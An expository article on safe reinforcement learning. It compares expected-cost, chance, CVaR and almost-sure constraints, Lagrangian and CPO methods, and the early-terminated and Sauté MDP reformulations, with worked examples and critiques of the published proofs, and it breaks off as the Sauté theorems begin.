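# Safe Reinforcement Learning by Early Termination and Remaining-Budget States

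## Constrained decision problems and what "safe" can mean in them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Safe reinforcement learning aims for an agent that earns as much reward as it can while keeping its total harm, on some numerical measure, within a budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some of the movements it might try would damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

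Researchers usually build the limit into the learning algorithm. Early termination and remaining-budget states instead build it into the task, which is then solved with an ordinary algorithm. How well this works depends a good deal on what "safe" means, and researchers use the word in at least four different senses.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state (Albrecht and Herrmann, 2024, lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes*). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

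"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether this holds depends partly on what the state includes. A car's position alone is not enough, because where the car goes next also depends on its speed. Including the speed brings the model much closer to being Markov.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state, a probability for each action. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

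$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a reward's weight shrinks the later it arrives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Tasks with a fixed end can use $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

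$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big).$$

In words, a state is worth the reward of the best action now plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. An agent that knows $V^*$ and the transition probabilities only has to compare actions one step ahead. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) stress in *Sauté RL* that, as a consequence of the equation and under mild assumptions, the best policy needs only the current state and not the history before it. They consider these properties central to all reinforcement learning algorithms.

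### A second signal, with a budget

One way to handle harm in this model is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Someone then has to choose how heavily to weigh harm against reward, and a small error in that weight can ruin the result. Achiam and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

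A constrained MDP keeps the two signals apart. Next to the reward, the agent receives a safety cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ at each step, and the designer sets a safety budget $d$ for the total cost of an episode,

$$C = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t).$$

Because the cost is never negative, an agent cannot recover budget it has already used. The framework, which Achiam and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, also allows several costs, each with its own limit.

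Many papers discount costs as they do rewards, which makes late harm count for less than early harm. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves costs undiscounted in one of its two problems, on the grounds that in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a current one. The formulas below also leave costs undiscounted, except where an algorithm needs the discount.

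### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

An agent that starts out knowing nothing has to try actions to learn what they do, and the problem of safe exploration arises because some of those actions are harmful. Standard exploration algorithms have strong guarantees, but *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that these guarantees assume ergodicity, which most physical systems violate. An MDP is ergodic if from any state some policy leads to any other state, so the agent can eventually recover from every mistake. A robot helicopter violates this assumption because it cannot recover from a crash on its own.

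Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only policies from which the agent could still return home, with a probability the user chooses, whenever someone recalls it. They proved that even deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm does it efficiently at scale), so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check. They also showed that listing the unsafe states and forbidding them is not enough. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state, and the difference lies in what each does over the whole run. The same is true of budgets, where a step that uses one unit may be harmless at first but exceed the budget after several such steps.

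Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe a harder obstacle. A Mars rover that must discover which ground is dangerous has no acceptable first action if it knows of no safe states. They therefore assume that the agent starts with a set of states it knows to be safe, and that safety changes smoothly between neighbouring states, so the agent can gradually expand its safe region. A method can guarantee safety from the first step only if the agent has some prior knowledge about what is safe. Wachi and Sui also remark that the safest policy is often to stay put, which earns no reward.

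An agent can break its budget while it is still learning (a training violation) or afterwards, with the finished policy. Which of these matters depends on where the training happens. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) noted that agents at the time were trained mostly or entirely in simulation. They expected this to change, because simulators struggle with things like human behaviour, and they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration.

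Claims about safe training differ in strength. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety during learning means that every policy the agent executes has an expected cost within the budget. Its theorem guarantees this with high probability, though single runs may still exceed the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the much harder goal of satisfying constraints with probability one, even during training. Sootla and colleagues write that their method does not address violations during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) measures safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps the agent took.

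### Four constraints on the same cost

The total cost $C$ varies from episode to episode because the environment is random and the policy may be too. A constraint has to give a single yes-or-no condition on this range of outcomes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven formulations, some of which limit the cost of each step. Four kinds of limit on the episode total matter most for comparing the rewritten tasks.

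The expected-cost constraint holds if the total cost, averaged over episodes, is within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

A constraint on the expected sum of costs is one of the most popular versions. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because an expected sum of costs has the same structure as an expected sum of rewards, so all the tools for working with value functions also apply to costs.

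The chance constraint holds if at most a share $\delta$ of episodes go over budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C > d) \le \delta.$$

It does not limit how far an episode can exceed the budget, so an episode that goes slightly over counts the same as one that exceeds the budget a thousandfold.

The conditional value-at-risk constraint, CVaR for short, repairs that by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes:

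$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\} \le d,$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the left side is the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes. (Authors do not agree on the labelling. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses $\alpha$ for the size of the bad tail itself, so it pays to check before comparing numbers.)

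The almost-sure constraint holds if every episode stays within the budget, apart from events of probability zero:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \le d) = 1.$$

For the same $d$, an agent that meets the almost-sure constraint also meets the other three. An agent that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the expected-cost constraint, and exceeds the budget in at most a share $1-\alpha$ of episodes. The reverse implications mostly do not hold, although a tight enough expected-cost limit can guarantee a chance constraint. Suppose that $C$ counts the steps an agent spends in unsafe states. The probability of at least one such step is never larger than the expected number of them, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a cost function of this kind. Discounting weakens the guarantee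 slightly, by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Meeting the chance constraint still does not guarantee meeting the expected-cost limit. An agent that spends ten steps in unsafe states in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, satisfies the 1% chance constraint, but its expected count is 0.1, ten times the limit.

The choice also affects what the agent has to remember. Achiam and colleagues cite a result that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy for the expected-cost problem depends only on the current state. Sootla and colleagues doubt this because they see no clear equivalent of the Bellman equation for constrained problems, and they think actions should depend on the constraint in some way. Their doubt seems justified for the almost-sure constraint, since an agent with one unit of budget left should act more cautiously than an agent with ten, and the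 ordinary state does not include the remaining budget.

### Two routes

A very small example makes the differences concrete. An agent chooses once per episode between two routes. The short route pays 10 and has a 5% chance of incurring a cost of 1. The long route pays 8 and is free of cost. The policy is a single number $p$, the probability of taking the short route, so

$$\text{expected reward} = 8 + 2p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = 0.05\,p.$$

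With no constraint, the agent always takes the short route. An expected budget of 0.1 does not change this, because the expected cost is only 0.05 even at $p = 1$. With an expected budget of 0.02, the policy must satisfy $0.05\,p \le 0.02$, so $p$ can be at most 0.4. The best policy then takes the short route in 40% of episodes and earns a mean reward of 8.8.

An almost-sure budget of 0 forces the agent to take the long route, for a reward of 8, because any $p$ above zero leaves some chance of a cost. A budget of 0.1 or 0.9 has the same effect, because the only possible costs are 0 and 1. At a budget of 1, the constraint no longer binds and the agent can always take the short route. Unlike the expected-cost constraint, the almost-sure constraint does not depend on the probability of the accident, which can be seen as a strength or a weakness.

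The other two constraints fall in between. If at most 1% of episodes may incur any cost, then $0.05\,p \le 0.01$, so $p = 0.2$ and the mean reward is 8.4. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$, the worst tenth of episodes has a mean cost of $0.05\,p / 0.1 = 0.5\,p$. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows the short route one time in five, whereas the same budget under the expected-cost constraint allowed it every time.

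The 40% policy doesn't make the short route any safer. Each trip along it still carries the full 5% risk, and the average falls only because other trips avoid it. Sootla and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated double pendulum, which they had designed so that doing the task well raised the safety cost. Algorithms that constrained the average learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average cost stayed within the limit, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely.

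### The Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization

The Lagrangian method puts a price $\lambda$, the multiplier, on each unit of safety cost and learns the price along with the policy. With $R$ for the total reward of an episode, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big).$$

For any fixed price this is an ordinary task with reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm alternates: it improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price by

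$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] - d)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it. Chow and colleagues extended the method to chance and CVaR constraints and proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies.

In the two-route example with an expected budget of 0.02, the penalty weight settles around 40, where both routes are worth the same ($10 - 0.05 \times 40 = 8$). But a learner that always switches fully to the better route keeps alternating between them. When the weight is below 40, it takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.03, which raises the weight. When the weight is above 40, it takes the long route and stays 0.02 under budget, which lowers the weight. Over many rounds it takes the short route 40% of the time, which is correct on average, but its current policy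 breaks the budget in each of those short-route rounds. Larger problems show a related weakness. Achiam and colleagues note that only the policy at convergence has to satisfy the constraint. In their tests, the cost spiked around iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the weight could not rise fast enough. In simpler tasks, starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

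Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, is Achiam and colleagues' answer to this. It tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit by taking small steps and checking the predicted cost of each one. The check uses the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$, which measures how much more return an action brings than the policy's average in that state, and its counterpart $A_C^{\pi}$ for costs. From the current policy $\pi_k$ the algorithm moves to

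$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}\big] \quad \text{s.t.} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \eta.$$

Here $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, and the expectations are over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new one would take. The last condition keeps the new action probabilities within a distance $\eta$ of the old ones (the "trust region"). The agent can estimate all of this from data it already has. In the restatement of CPO in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the surrogates match the true quantities in value and slope at the current policy but become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it, which is why the steps are small.

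Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one update can go wrong:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.01$ the second term comes to about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, and although $\epsilon_C$ shrinks as the two policies get closer, nobody would certify a robot on that basis. The case for CPO is mostly experimental, and the experiments disagree. In Achiam and colleagues' own tests CPO held the cost near its limit in every environment, and almost exactly at it in the two simplest, while the Lagrangian method kept over- and undershooting. Ray and colleagues later found that approximation errors stopped CPO from fully satisfying the constraint, whereas a simple Lagrangian method found policies that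 satisfied it and still earned a fair return; that summary of their results comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) attributes part of the trouble to the extra steps that CPO has to take to recover after a violation, which do not always work well in practice.

### Changing the task instead

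Both standard methods, in the forms above, constrain the expected cost, and both require changes to the learning algorithm. Sun and colleagues argue that CPO is so closely tied to trust-region algorithms that it is hard to implement and to adapt to others. The alternative is to change the task rather than the algorithm. Sun and colleagues end the episode once the agent exceeds its budget (the early-terminated MDP). Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and apply a large penalty at every step after the agent exceeds it (the Sauté MDP). They make both changes in a wrapper around the environment. A later variant ends the episode with a probability that grows with the violation. In each case the learner receives a task with one reward and no separate constraint, so any algorithm that can maximise a return can work on it. Whether the resulting policy is safe, and in which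 of the four senses, depends on how well the rewritten task matches the original one.

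## Ending the episode when the budget is exceeded

The simplest way to build a budget into a task is to stop the episode when the agent exceeds it. Sun and colleagues motivate this by observing that people who run into danger usually stop at once, and rarely learn how to behave safely in the middle of it. An agent also has little reason to learn how to act after exceeding the budget, because a good policy never exceeds it. Stopping also shortens the episodes and leaves fewer policies to search through.

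### A training trick from simulated walking

Researchers who train simulated bodies to move were already using early termination, mainly to speed up learning. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate example motions, ended an episode when the character touched the ground in an undesirable way. Without this rule, every training episode ran for the full 20 seconds, and a character that had fallen could end up miming the motion while lying on the ground. Early termination prevented this and proved crucial for many of the skills, although most of the figures come from a single training run. The researchers used the rule only for training, not for the final test. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (2019) describes a similar rule, which ends the episode when any bone other than the feet touches the ground.

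Recent papers still end episodes early. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which simulates the bodies of rats, flies and other animals, does this to keep unrecoverable states out of the training data. *DeVI* (2026) ends an episode when a simulated person handling an object strays too far from the reference motion.

It is less clear which constrained objective, if any, an agent optimises when it trains this way. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues raise this question in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Sun and colleagues had given one answer in 2021, for tasks without randomness.

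### The early-terminated MDP

The method starts from a constrained MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, where the next state is a deterministic function $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ of the current state and action. The method makes four changes to this MDP.

First, they add an end state $s_e$, which is absorbing: once the agent is there, it stays there. Second, they keep a running total of the safety cost,

$$b_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k .$$

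Third, they change the transitions so that overspending leads to the end state:

$$\mathcal{T}'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{T}(s,a) & \text{if } b \le d,\\ s_e & \text{if } b > d. \end{cases}$$

Fourth, they replace the reward after overspending with a termination reward $r_e$, which is usually negative:

$$r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le d,\\ r_e & \text{if } b > d. \end{cases}$$

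The result is the early-terminated MDP. The episode ends only when the total cost exceeds $d$, so an agent whose total is exactly $d$ continues.

The termination reward is needed because ending the episode may not be enough to deter the agent from exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about an earlier framework that ends the episode at the violation but lets the agent keep the reward it has earned. The agent then has an incentive to choose unsafe actions, since it can collect a large reward before the episode ends.

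The definition is ambiguous about how often the agent receives $r_e$. Suppose an episode has 8 steps, the budget is 2, and the agent incurs its third unit of cost at step 5. Taken literally, the formulas give the agent $r_e$ at every step from 5 to 8. In the proof below, the agent keeps its ordinary reward for step 5 and receives $r_e$ once. The published algorithm does the same, adding $r_e$ to the reward for the step that exceeds the budget and then ending the episode.

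The timing is also slightly off. The proof updates the running total only after each step, with $b_{t+1} = b_t + c_t$. If the reward formula used that total, an agent could exceed the budget on the last step without penalty, because there would be no later step at which to apply one. Applying $r_e$ immediately, as the algorithm does, prevents this.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

By Proposition 1, if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the original constrained MDP. To prove this, let $\Pi^c$ be the set of policies whose total cost stays within the budget.

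Under any policy in $\Pi^c$, the running total never exceeds $d$, so the changed transitions and reward never apply. The agent visits the same states and earns the same rewards in both tasks, so the policy has the same value in both.

Now take a policy outside $\Pi^c$, and let $h_\pi$ be the step at which it breaks the budget. In the early-terminated MDP it earns its ordinary rewards up to that step, then $r_e$, and nothing more. The best achievable value is therefore the larger of two numbers:

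$$V^*_{ET} = \max\left\{ \max_{\pi \in \Pi^c} V^{\pi}_c,\;\; \max_{\pi \notin \Pi^c} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r(s_t,a_t) + r_e \Big) \right\}.$$

Lowering $r_e$ reduces the best return a policy can get if it exceeds the budget, but doesn't change the best return available within the budget. Once exceeding the budget gives the lower return, the best policy must stay within the budget, and it also solves the original problem.

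The argument holds only if at least one policy stays within the budget. If none does, the original problem has no solution, but the early-terminated MDP still has a best policy, which exceeds the budget. A learning algorithm would return that policy without any sign that the original problem has no solution.

### Chance and memory

The proof assumes that the task is deterministic. If the policy is deterministic too, it produces a single path with a single total cost from a given start, so an expected-cost constraint is equivalent to an almost-sure one. With random transitions, a policy may stay within the budget in most episodes and exceed it in a few, so the two constraints are no longer equivalent and the proof does not apply. Sun and colleagues state the determinism assumption, but some of the environments in their experiments are random.

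Although the running total $b$ is part of the state, Sun and colleagues also restrict the policy to ignore it, so that $\pi(s,b) = \pi(s)$. They do this because they want a policy for the original task, where $b$ is not part of the state.

A deterministic policy can miss out on reward if it ignores the cost accumulated so far. Suppose there is one state, two steps and a budget of 1. At each step the agent can grab, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or wait, which gives no reward and no cost. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state must choose the same action twice, so it either exceeds the budget or earns nothing. A policy that also depends on the accumulated cost can grab once and then wait, for a reward of 1.

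Proposition 1 still holds here because it compares the two tasks over the same restricted set of policies, and waiting twice is the best policy in that set for both tasks. But the early-terminated MDP was attractive because an ordinary algorithm could solve it. If the algorithm observes both $s$ and $b$, it will find the policy that grabs once, which is better than the best policy in the restricted set. If it observes only $s$, the task is no longer Markov, because the same action in the same state sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't.

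If costs are random, the loss from ignoring $b$ can be arbitrarily large. In an example by McMahan and Zhu, the first step uses up the whole budget with probability one half and otherwise uses none of it. On the second step, the agent may take a prize worth $x$, which uses the whole budget. An agent that knows what it has spent takes the prize whenever the budget is still intact and earns $x/2$ on average, while an agent that doesn't know can never risk taking it and earns nothing. Milosevic and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that stopping rules that depend only on the current state and action cannot reproduce an exact per-episode budget unless the state includes the accumulated cost.

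### Loose and tight constraints

Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best policy for the unconstrained task already satisfies it, and tight if it doesn't. In the two-route example, an almost-sure budget of 0 is tight, while a budget of 1 is loose because the agent can take the short route every time.

The constraints in simulated walking are mostly loose, meaning that they leave the best policy unchanged. A robot rewarded for moving forward gains nothing by falling over, so a rule against falling only helps the agent find that policy. In a maze with lava, however, the shortest path to the goal may cross the lava, and an agent that ignores the constraint will learn to take it.

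The long record of early termination in locomotion is weak evidence that it works as a safety method, because in those tasks stopping the episode helps the agent find a policy that would earn high reward even without termination. Under a tight constraint, the agent has to give up reward it could otherwise earn, and whether it does so depends on $r_e$.

Sun and colleagues also separate binary tasks from budget tasks. In a binary task, such as the lava maze, no cost is acceptable, so $d = 0$. The agent doesn't need to track its total cost, because the total is zero for as long as the episode lasts. Adding the single state $s_e$ is therefore enough to make the task an ordinary MDP.

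### Does stopping early make learning cheaper?

For a special kind of binary task, Sun and colleagues argue that early termination also reduces the amount of learning needed. Some set of states $\mathcal{S}_c$ is unsafe, entering it costs 1, and an agent that has entered it can never leave. They measure learning by regret, which adds up, over all episodes, how much less the agent's policy earns than the best one:

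$$R_T(\mathcal{L}) = \sum_{k=1}^{\lfloor T/H \rfloor} \big( V_{\pi^*} - V_{\pi_k} \big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the learning algorithm, $T$ is the number of steps and $\pi_k$ is the policy used in episode $k$. The bound used for deterministic tasks is $2H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Some algorithm never exceeds this regret on any task, and for every algorithm there is some task on which its regret is at least this large.

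Early termination merges all the unsafe states into one, which leaves $|\mathcal{S}| - |\mathcal{S}_c| + 1$ states to learn about. Dividing one bound by the other gives Corollary 1. There is an algorithm $\mathcal{L}_{ET}$ for the early-terminated MDP such that, for any algorithm $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the original task,

$$\frac{\text{regret of } \mathcal{L}_c \text{ at its largest}}{\text{regret of } \mathcal{L}_{ET} \text{ at its largest}} \ge \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{|\mathcal{S}| - |\mathcal{S}_c| + 1}.$$

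With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the right side is $100/61 \approx 1.64$, so learning on the original task would incur at least 64% more regret. With 90 unsafe states the right side is about 9, and with one unsafe state it is exactly 1.

However, the corollary's figure of 1.64 compares regret bounds from very different tasks. To get a lower bound for constrained tasks, Sun and colleagues take a hard unconstrained task and add a constraint so loose that every policy satisfies it. In that task the agent can't enter an unsafe state, and early termination never happens. The upper bound in the denominator comes from tasks in which 40 of the 100 states are unsafe.

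The claim about "any algorithm" can't be right for a single task. An algorithm working on the original task also receives the safety cost, so it can ignore everything after the first cost in an episode and otherwise do exactly what $\mathcal{L}_{ET}$ does. It then uses the same policies on the safe states in every episode, so its regret, measured in the same way, is equal and the ratio is 1.

The bounds are also too loose for the corollary. Sun and colleagues take them from Wen and Van Roy (2013), *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*. A longer version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, describes the hard task, which has $K$ pairs of states with two actions. In each pair, one action leads to the highest reward for the rest of the episode and the other to the lowest, and an adversary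 makes the agent's first guess wrong. With rewards between $-1$ and $1$, each wrong guess loses $2H$, so the total regret is at least $2HK$, or $H|\mathcal{S}|$. The corollary's bound for a task of this size would be $4H|\mathcal{S}|$, and this factor of four could easily outweigh a ratio of 1.64.

Wen and Van Roy's bounds also grow in proportion to the largest absolute reward, a factor that Sun and colleagues leave out. If ordinary rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, a termination reward $r_e$ of $-10$ multiplies the bound by ten. The real effect is much smaller if the agent receives $r_e$ only once. In a 100-step episode, the largest possible loss then rises from 200 to 210.

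Early termination still has a more modest benefit, which is that it stops an algorithm from spending effort after a violation on states it should never visit. It does this without any change to the algorithm. It also saves steps, which the corollary doesn't take into account. If an untrained agent typically breaks the limit at step 10 of 100, ending episodes there allows ten times as many episodes in the same number of steps. The drawback is that the agent rarely gets past the states near its starting point, which is why Sun and colleagues paired the method with a recurrent network.

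### Treating any cost as fatal

Budget tasks allow some cost. Sun and colleagues use three: a point robot that may incur up to 25 units of cost per episode, a simulated car that may incur up to 50, and a task of gathering apples among bombs with a budget of 0.1, meaning one bomb every ten games on average. They write that the state in such tasks should include both the budget left and the time left. The time matters because an agent with five units of budget and three steps left has no reason to conserve its budget.

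The main experiments use a simpler method, which the paper calls a tightened approximation. This method sets the budget to zero and ends the episode at the first cost of any kind. Every budget task becomes binary, so the agent needs no running total.

The approximation is conservative, because a policy that never incurs a cost satisfies every budget. But the agent gives up any reward that it could have earned by incurring some cost within the budget. In the car task, Sun and colleagues found that the tightened version earned more reward, at lower cost, than a version with the extended state. Every zero-cost policy is also available to an agent with a budget of 50, so the best policy with the budget earns at least as much reward. The extended task must therefore have been harder to learn.

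Sun and colleagues give a counterexample to the tightened approximation in an appendix. An agent starts in the middle of a map, enclosed by a rectangle of ground that incurs a cost. It must cross the rectangle to complete the task, and its budget of 1 allows one crossing. Under the tightened approximation, the episode ends as soon as the agent tries to cross, so it never learns how to act on the other side, however long it trains.

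They suggest that such cases may not come up in practice, but this seems optimistic. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a vehicle driving between two cities, where the cost is the fuel it burns and the budget is the size of its tank. If any cost ends the episode, the vehicle can never make the trip. For tasks that require some cost, Sun and colleagues say that the agent has to use the extended state, which includes the remaining budget.

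## Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The Sauté ("safety augmented") MDP includes the remaining budget in the agent's observation. If the agent exceeds the budget, the episode continues, but the agent receives a penalty at every remaining step. Sootla and colleagues treat the remaining budget as a measure of risk, because the agent has fewer safe ways to continue as costs add up.

### Two safe routes that cross

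*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022), which introduced the Simmer method, uses a cartoon to show why the agent needs to know its remaining budget. A robot has to cross a round hazard to reach its goal, and it incurs a cost for every unit of time it spends inside. A green route and a blue route through the hazard both stay within the budget. The routes cross at one point, and a robot that arrives there on the green route and leaves on the blue one exceeds the budget.

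The cartoon has no numbers, so suppose the budget is 5 units. The green route uses 4 units before the crossing and 1 after it, while the blue route uses 1 before and 4 after. Each route uses 5 in total. Switching from green to blue at the crossing uses 8, while switching from blue to green uses 2. A robot can therefore take the blue exit safely with 4 units left, but not with 1.

Now suppose the blue exit is faster and earns more reward. A robot that observes only its position has to follow the same rule no matter how it arrived. If it always leaves by the green exit, it gives up reward whenever it has enough budget left for the blue one. If it ever leaves by the blue exit after arriving on the green route, it exceeds the budget.

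Including the remaining budget in the state helps only if the robot can be in the same place with different amounts left. If the start is fixed, nothing is random and the robot passes each place only once, it always reaches the crossing with the same amount left, and the extra variable adds nothing. The experiments in *Sauté RL* are consistent with this. Removing the budget from the state hurt performance badly in the double pendulum, but not in a single pendulum that always started from nearly the same position. In the Simmer paper, Sootla and colleagues concede that some problems don't need the extra state, and add that the same is true of any other state variable.

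### Deriving the safety state

*Sauté RL* minimises a task cost, whereas the formulas below use a reward $r$ equal to minus that cost. They keep the paper's symbol $l_t$ for the safety cost of step $t$, which earlier formulas called $c_t$.

The constraint limits the discounted total of the safety costs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_l^t\, l_t \le d.$$

The safety discount factor $\gamma_l$ can differ from the factor $\gamma$ for rewards. After step $t$, the unspent budget is

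$$w_t = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t} \gamma_l^m\, l_m .$$

This number is awkward as part of the state, because a cost of 1 reduces it by $\gamma_l^t$, which depends on the time. The agent would need a clock to predict the next value. Sootla and colleagues remove the clock by rescaling. They define the safety state as $z_t = w_{t-1}/\gamma_l^t$, with $z_0 = d$, and it follows that

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma_l^t\, l_t}{\gamma_l^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}.$$

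The next safety state depends only on the current one and the current step's cost. That cost depends only on the current state and action, so the pair $(s,z)$ is Markov.

With $\gamma_l = 1$, the safety state is the remaining budget. With a smaller $\gamma_l$, it rises whenever the agent avoids a cost. At $\gamma_l = 0.9$, a safety state of 10 becomes 11.1 after one cost-free step. It rises because later harm counts for less, so the same budget covers more of it. But the number soon stops looking like a remaining budget, since even at $\gamma_l = 0.99$ it doubles after 69 cost-free steps. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_l = 1$ for Sauté in all their experiments.

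### One limit on the total, or a limit at every step

A constraint on the total cost concerns the whole episode, while a learning algorithm receives its rewards one step at a time. To move the constraint into the reward, Sootla and colleagues replace it with a condition for every step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_l^k\, l_k \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma_l^k\, l_k \le d \;\text{ for all } t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_t \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } t.$$

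The equivalence holds because safety costs are never negative. The running total therefore never decreases, so if the final total is within the budget, every earlier total is too.

If costs could be negative, the step-by-step condition would be stricter than the original. For example, with a budget of 1, an episode with a cost of 2 followed by a cost of −1 meets the budget in total but exceeds it after the first step.

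### The Sauté MDP

The condition $z_t \ge 0$ now goes into the reward. In the ideal version, overspending is infinitely bad. In the reward form that Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use to describe the method, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_\infty(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -\infty & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

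No learning algorithm can average infinite rewards, so Sootla and colleagues use a finite overspending penalty $n$:

$$\tilde r_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The states of the Sauté MDP $\widetilde{\mathcal M}_n$ are the pairs $(s,z)$, and its actions are the same as before. The ordinary state follows $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the safety state follows the update above, and the reward is $\tilde r_n$. Once the agent exceeds its safety budget, the penalty replaces the ordinary reward, so the agent can't earn any more reward by continuing the task.

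### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers deterministic tasks. It relates three problems, in which $R(\pi)$ is the discounted reward of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ its discounted safety cost:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \;\text{ s.t. } C(\pi) \le d, \qquad \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)\big\}, \qquad \max_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \tilde r_\infty(s_t,z_t,a_t).$$

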